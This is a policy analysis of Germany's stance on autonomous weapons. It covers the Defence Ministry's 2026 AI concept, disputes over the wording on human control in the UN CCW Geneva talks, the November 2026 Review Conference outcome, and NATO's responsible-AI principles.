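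The ministry's rule of thumb does not settle every case. Airliners and merchant ships share the air and sea with warplanes and warships, and the concept includes no method for deciding how much human involvement a particular place requires.

The sentence is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the chapter, where the ministry writes that people keep control over critical decisions and that AI supports them rather than deciding autonomously. The Bundeswehr (2026) similarly writes on its website that people should continue to make the important decisions. If choosing whom or what to attack is a critical decision, a weapon that chooses its own targets breaks this principle. The passages are consistent only if the critical decision is the earlier one to release the weapon within certain limits. The ministry probably means this, but it does not define "critical decision".

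The rules are also slightly unclear about who is responsible. In a chapter on documentation, the ministry asks projects to name a responsible person "or system component" for every decision, although a component cannot stand trial. This may be careless drafting of a rule about technical records, since the ministry insists elsewhere that responsibility stays with people. The same chapter calls for complete records of how safety-critical systems reach their decisions, which would help investigators after a mistaken attack. But when members of parliament asked who would be liable if a software error led an autonomous system to attack civilians, the federal government replied that it could make a legal assessment only in a specific case.

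### Two examples from the ministry

Answering questions from the investigative newsroom CORRECTIV in September 2026, the ministry described two situations in which a weapon could act without further human interaction (Eckert 2026, *Autonome Waffen*). In the first, a ship's defences fight off approaching missiles, drones or attack boats on their own once a person has released them. The second is suppressive fire against enemy positions, meant to keep the enemy under cover while isolated soldiers are rescued.

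The ship is the easier case to justify. Several missiles may arrive within seconds, too fast for a person to confirm each shot, and navies have used automatic defences against them for decades. Attack boats are more troubling targets because they may have crews, and a fishing boat could be nearby. Still, the ship's crew has chosen to switch on the system, which reacts to things that approach the ship.

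Suppressive fire is aimed at places where people are, and on land civilians may be close by. Soldiers can be cut off in a town as easily as in open country, and the ministry's example, as Eckert reports it, is not limited to either. The ministry's example therefore goes further than the concept's own examples of low human involvement, which come from the air and the sea.

How much further this goes depends on who picks the positions. If a soldier marks them and the weapon only aims and fires, this is similar to calling in artillery. If the weapon finds the positions itself, it also has to determine whether the people in them are enemy soldiers. The ministry's phrase, "without further human interaction", is compatible with both cases.

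Neither system would normally be a lethal autonomous weapon under footnote 11, because a person releases the ship's defences and the main aim of suppressive fire is to pin the enemy down. Germany could therefore use both and keep calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons without contradicting itself.

### Has the ministry loosened human control?

Eckert reads the new concept as allowing weapons to act independently as long as a person is involved somewhere in the chain, and thinks this differs from the government's position in 2020. In an answer to the Left party that year (Drucksache 19/19638), the government wrote that a person must decide on, control and take responsibility for the use of a weapon, along with its limits and conditions. In particular, the decision to use lethal force had to remain with people.

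The ministry's spokeswoman replied that the decision to use military force stays with people, and that how far a weapon's partly autonomous functions may go depends on the case.

The written principle has hardly changed since 2020. The 2020 wording already concerned the use of the weapon as a whole, with its limits and conditions, which sounds much like the 2026 mission frame. It did not clearly require a person to confirm each target. It was also an answer to parliament rather than a regulation, so it is weak evidence of what the forces' rules allowed at the time.

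But Eckert is right that the emphasis has moved. In 2020 the government stressed what people must keep control of, while in 2026 the ministry spells out what they may leave to the machine. Someone reading the older answer could reasonably have assumed that a person would approve each lethal attack, but the new concept doesn't allow that assumption. The difference matters to an officer writing the instructions for a new weapon, even if the ministry believes it has only made an old position clearer.

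The ministry's reply is true but leaves out how much a single decision can cover. A person decides on the use of force both when approving one shot at one tank and when releasing a weapon for an hour against whatever it recognises as hostile. When asked which steps of the kill chain a person must carry out, the spokeswoman said the ministry could not give a general answer. Some flexibility is sensible, since a frigate under missile attack and a patrol in a town need different rules, but refusing to name any step is harder to justify.

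Marxsen (2026) argues in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg* that the idea of relevant human control, which is central to the international debate, still needs a clearer definition. *Stegner fordert klarere Regeln für KI-Waffen* (2026) reported in December that Ralf Stegner, a member of parliament from the defence minister's party, the Social Democrats, wanted clearer rules on the Bundeswehr's use of autonomous weapons and referred to the AI concept.

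Frank Sauer, a political scientist, complained, apparently before the concept came out, that Germany lacks an up-to-date, binding and official strategy for autonomy in weapons. The concept is official and recent, but it falls short of such a strategy because it doesn't set out which tasks the Bundeswehr wants weapons to do alone. The ministry could answer much of the criticism by publishing limits on duration, area and types of target for different kinds of operation. It already requires commanders to set these limits for every mission.

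## What has Germany argued at the United Nations and in NATO?

At the United Nations, Germany has pursued a ban on fully autonomous weapons and rules for those under human control, the two aims the government described to parliament. But its diplomats have accepted looser wording about what human control means.

### How the Geneva talks work

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states. The CCW is a framework treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. Rules on autonomous weapons could become another protocol. Since 2017 the members have discussed them in a Group of Governmental Experts, where diplomats speak for their governments. Observer states, the Red Cross and campaign groups can comment on drafts but cannot take part in decisions.

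From 2024 to 2026 the group's task was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", which left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. The quotation comes from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial, machine-generated transcript of the group's last session. Because the group works by consensus, a single state can block a result.

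States have used that power. Hertwig (2022) attributed the 2021 failure to regulate autonomous weapons to resistance from Russia and the United States. Russia then boycotted a round of talks in March 2022, shortly after invading Ukraine. That summer, *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Hoffberger-Pippan, Vohs and Köhler, 2022) compared the new German government's promise to work for a ban to the labour of Sisyphus and suggested considering other formats.

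Germany stayed with the CCW. It has called the convention "uniquely suited" to the task, and according to a United Nations transcript, its delegation described the expert group as the only appropriate forum. The usual argument for the CCW is that the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all belong to it. Supporters of a ban could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as they did for landmines in the 1990s, but the states with the most advanced weapons would probably stay out. Within the CCW, however, those same states can weaken any text.

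### From a political declaration to a draft

Germany did not always press for binding rules. The Belgian broadcaster BRF reported from an earlier round of talks that Germany and France had proposed a political declaration as a compromise between states that wanted a ban and opponents such as the United States and Israel.

By November 2024, Germany (2024) had promised in a working paper for the CCW's annual meeting to work towards "an effective prohibition of fully autonomous weapons systems" and towards regulating weapons with autonomous functions. Germany argued that states should develop, deploy and use any weapon only "within a framework of human control". It said that states broadly agreed on the substance, whatever words they used for the human role. It also welcomed the group's discussion of unintended bias in weapons, including gender bias.

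The ban may be narrower than it sounds. On 1 September 2026 the EU, speaking for its members, said the text should prohibit weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering or are indiscriminate, weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, and weapons that nobody could use in line with humanitarian law. Humanitarian law already rules out using such weapons, so the ban would add little to it. Ireland answered this kind of objection by saying that the CCW exists because general principles need spelling out when technology changes. A specific ban would at least give the lawyers who review new weapons a firmer standard to test them against.

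Many campaigners want to ban all autonomous weapons that target people. *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, a commentary by the British campaign group Article 36, described such a ban as critical for protecting civilians but unlikely in the near term. Germany did not call for one in its 2024 paper, although the Defence Ministry's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon covers only weapons meant for use against people.

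In September 2025 Germany joined a group of states that wanted to move from discussion to negotiation. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), made on behalf of 39 member states and three observers, called the draft under discussion a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument. The draft prohibited some autonomous weapons and restricted the design and use of others, which matched Germany's two-part position. France and 12 other NATO states also signed, but the United Kingdom did not.

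Article 36 described joining such a statement as "a very low level of ask", and the 42 states left open whether the instrument should be a binding treaty. The statement was still useful because it put on record that these states did not need another round of discussion first.

### A new phrase for human control

According to Eckert, diplomats first talked about a "human in the loop", then meaningful human control, and later context-appropriate human judgement and control. The 2025 joint statement noted "growing convergence" around the last phrase. Eckert writes that the ministry's AI concept also says Germany has committed itself to such judgement and control.

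"Meaningful" suggests a minimum that applies everywhere, whereas "context-appropriate" lets the human role vary with the situation. Armed forces can accept the newer phrase more easily, but it is harder to enforce. Sweden reminded the group in September 2026 that many states already saw the phrase as a compromise.

The compromise did not hold. According to the United Nations transcript of 1 September 2026, the United States said that the group had never agreed on the term "human control", and that control and judgement were not legal standards in their own right. Turkey took a similar view of the law. Israel objected that "human judgement and control", read as one idea, suggests continuous supervision.

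An earlier draft went further than any of them would accept. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists among the draft's elements a prohibition on using autonomous weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. The EU's September 2026 list of prohibitions does not include this one.

The group discussed the draft again from 2 to 6 March 2026. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, argued in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that nobody can be truly responsible for a weapon without meaningful human control over it, and that users must understand how the system works. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a new version on 5 June and further suggestions in August. One suggestion was to change "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement".

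The new word order affects the meaning because "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". Portugal warned that readers could take it to allow control without a person. Egypt feared that human judgement would become secondary to technical mechanisms. The United States welcomed the change and pointed out that weapons have contained automated controls for decades.

Germany preferred the old order of the words but said that the content of these paragraphs mattered more. This was consistent with its relaxed attitude to terminology in 2024 and probably helped the chair find agreement. But the states that had asked for the change evidently thought the order mattered, and Germany accepted the change without naming anything it wanted in return.

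Stop Killer Robots welcomed another edit, which removed the phrase "appropriate level". It argued that the level of judgement and control should always be sufficient, and that only the measures for achieving it should vary. This distinction is sensible because it lets the safeguards vary without allowing too little control anywhere.

### What Germany said on 1 September 2026

The final session began on 31 August. Brazil again read a joint statement, this time for 39 member states including Germany, with support from Nigeria and Thailand. They said the June draft could serve as the basis for negotiations and placed "special importance" on human judgement and control.

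The next day the group discussed the human role in detail. Ireland proposed a sentence that would require people to retain the judgement needed to determine that a weapon's effects will comply with humanitarian law, and to keep the capacity to act on that judgement "throughout the operation of the system".

Germany liked most of this sentence and found it simpler than the chair's version. But it wanted to delete the last six words because it thought they might imply constant direct control or oversight for as long as the weapon is in use. The German ambassador said that humanitarian law does not require this, and the same Irish text had just stated that control need not be constant.

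Eckert presents the intervention as part of a German push for more leeway for autonomous weapons. The remark about constant control is weak evidence of that, because hardly anyone in the room disagreed with it. Ireland, Austria, Chile, Switzerland and Stop Killer Robots all accepted that control need not be constant. The Red Cross said that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in each attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly, according to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session.

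The proposed deletion supports Eckert's reading better. Ireland had explained that it wanted to stop a single decision before launch from replacing human judgement indefinitely, because that decision means less the longer the weapon operates. It said it was not asking for constant control. Suppose a drone searches a valley for tanks for an hour, and a column of refugees enters after 40 minutes. Ireland's sentence would require that somebody can still respond, while a commander who set careful limits beforehand might have done enough under Germany's shorter version.

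Singapore offered a practical argument for Germany's side, that an air defence system may have only seconds to respond, so nobody could intervene meaningfully while it is working. Turkey pointed out that an enemy may jam the link to a weapon. These are good reasons for exceptions, but they apply much less to a slow drone with a working radio. Ireland said that existing practice already meets its standard, and Austria rejected any wording that would make a one-off authorisation enough.

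Germany also supported deleting a reference to limits on the number of attacks a weapon can carry out on its own. It argued that such a limit might not suit every case, and that limits on the scale of an operation already covered the point. Czechia gave the example of a defence against many incoming threats, which may have to fire very often in a short time.

The Red Cross, Ireland, Egypt and others wanted the reference restored, and Egypt called it one of the few safeguards that anyone could count and verify. Stop Killer Robots said that a system able to make an unlimited number of attacks seemed neither lawful nor acceptable. The critics have the stronger case because, as the Red Cross pointed out, the draft required only that users be able to set such limits. A ship's crew could therefore have set a very high limit, or none, while the commander of an attack drone set a low one.

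Germany took a stricter line than some other states on changes that a weapon makes to its own targets or mission. The draft required a person to carry out or authorise any substantial change of this kind. Germany supported deleting the words "while active in an operational context", so that the rule would apply at all times. Turkey wanted to keep them, partly for weapons that have to defend themselves after losing contact.

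The Red Cross also asked the group to limit autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", a restriction that an earlier draft had included and that Germany did not mention. A tank is a military objective by nature, but a farmhouse becomes one only while soldiers use it, and they may have left by the time the weapon strikes. The limit would probably affect one use the German ministry has in mind, suppressive fire against enemy positions, when those positions are in ordinary buildings.

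### The September text and the November decision

The group adopted its report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) welcomed several elements of the report, which describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, and restricts systems that cannot comply.

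According to the same account, Russia, the United States and other states had weakened the draft. The final version no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, or whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It also refers only to humanitarian law, while the draft had covered international law as a whole. These were losses for Germany, because the joint statements it had signed supported restrictions on design as well as use, and the EU had wanted both the wider legal reference and human control over the whole life of a weapon.

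The description of a lethal autonomous weapon is awkward for Germany for a different reason. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair recorded the group's understanding of it before the adoption. The test is whether a system is *capable* of identifying, selecting and attacking targets, regardless of the purpose it was designed for. The group had considered and rejected proposals based on purpose. A system still fits the description if people choose only a category of targets and the system picks the individual objects.

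The German ministry's definition depends on the weapon's purpose and also requires the weapon to learn from its attacks. A drone that finds and destroys vehicles on its own therefore counts as a lethal autonomous weapon under the Geneva description but not under the ministry's definition. In the Geneva talks, Germany supported saying that the components "can" identify, select and engage a target, and accepted a mention of lethal force only if the text still covered attacks in which nobody dies. The Geneva description is a working one and does not bind the Bundeswehr, but the ministry will find it harder to defend its own definition now that German diplomats have helped to agree a much wider one.

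By September, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, including 70 CCW members, more than half the membership. The question then went to the Review Conference, which meets every few years and can give the expert group a new task. During the conference, the Red Cross appealed to states to act immediately. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), dated 18 November, still uses "meaningful human control" in its headline, a phrase the diplomats had dropped.

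The conference ended early on 21 November with less than most members wanted. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) cites a swissinfo report that nearly 100 countries had favoured negotiating a binding ban and that the United States was among those opposed to a mandate for such negotiations. The members agreed instead to start drafting an instrument to regulate the use of lethal autonomous weapons, without committing to make it legally binding.

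Stop Killer Robots called the outcome disappointing and the lowest common denominator, while the Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, saw it as a significant step forward. Measured against what Germany had asked for, it is roughly half a success, because states will now draft a text, as the joint statements demanded, but the result may still be a declaration that no court could apply. Article 36 had predicted in 2025 that Russia, the United States or others might insist on something short of a legal instrument.

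### Votes and declarations outside the CCW

Germany voted for the UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, and for its first resolution on military AI in general, which the Netherlands and South Korea introduced in 2024. The Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block its resolutions, but they are not binding.

Germany made clear that it did not want talks in New York to replace those in Geneva. In its 2024 paper, it thanked Austria, which had led the work on that year's resolution on autonomous weapons, for underlining the central role of the expert group. It hoped the meeting planned in New York for 2025 would complement the group's work. This fits Germany's commitment to the CCW, but it also means that Germany has not used the larger majorities in New York to get around the states that block progress in Geneva.

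It has supported three political initiatives as well:

- The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy dates from 2023. It covers military AI as a whole and commits states to measures such as legal reviews, training and careful testing.
- The REAIM summits (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023, bring governments together with companies and researchers.
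- The Paris Declaration of February 2025 deals specifically with human control over weapons that use AI. Its supporters reject weapons that make life-and-death decisions completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command.

None of these is legally binding. The Paris declaration is the closest to Germany's own position, and it has the same weakness as the ministry's definition, since a state can easily promise not to use a weapon *completely* outside human control. Weapons that a person releases within limits and then leaves alone are harder cases, and the declaration does not say how tight those limits must be.

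### NATO's principles and toolkit

NATO focuses on how allies develop and use military AI, and leaves treaties to the UN. Its 2021 AI strategy sets out six principles of responsible use. Allies should use AI lawfully, keep people responsible and accountable for it, and take steps to reduce bias. Systems should be explainable and traceable, reliable, and governable.

Of NATO's principles, governability is the most relevant to weapons. It means that people can detect unintended consequences and disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The German ministry's list of rules doesn't include a power to stop an attack, but its conformity check covers NATO's principles. If the people who carry out that check take governability seriously, an attack drone that no one can stop should have trouble passing.

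NATO's principles also include explainability, traceability and reliability, which were among the principles cut from the UN's Geneva report in September 2026. The United States and Germany have both accepted them in NATO. A state can follow a principle as policy and still refuse to let it become part of a legal instrument. For the Bundeswehr, NATO's standards are therefore stricter on these points than anything the CCW has agreed.

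The principles are too general for a project team to apply directly. NATO has been developing an assessment toolkit to help teams check whether a particular system meets them, and Germany intends to adopt it if NATO's trials succeed. The toolkit could supply some of the thresholds that the ministry's own rules lack, and it would make it easier for allies to trust each other's systems in joint operations. But because it is meant for all kinds of military AI, it is unlikely to settle how long a drone may search for targets on its own.

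Germany's influence on the principles is hard to isolate. NATO decides by consensus, so Germany had to agree to them, but allies negotiate such texts in private and publish only the result.
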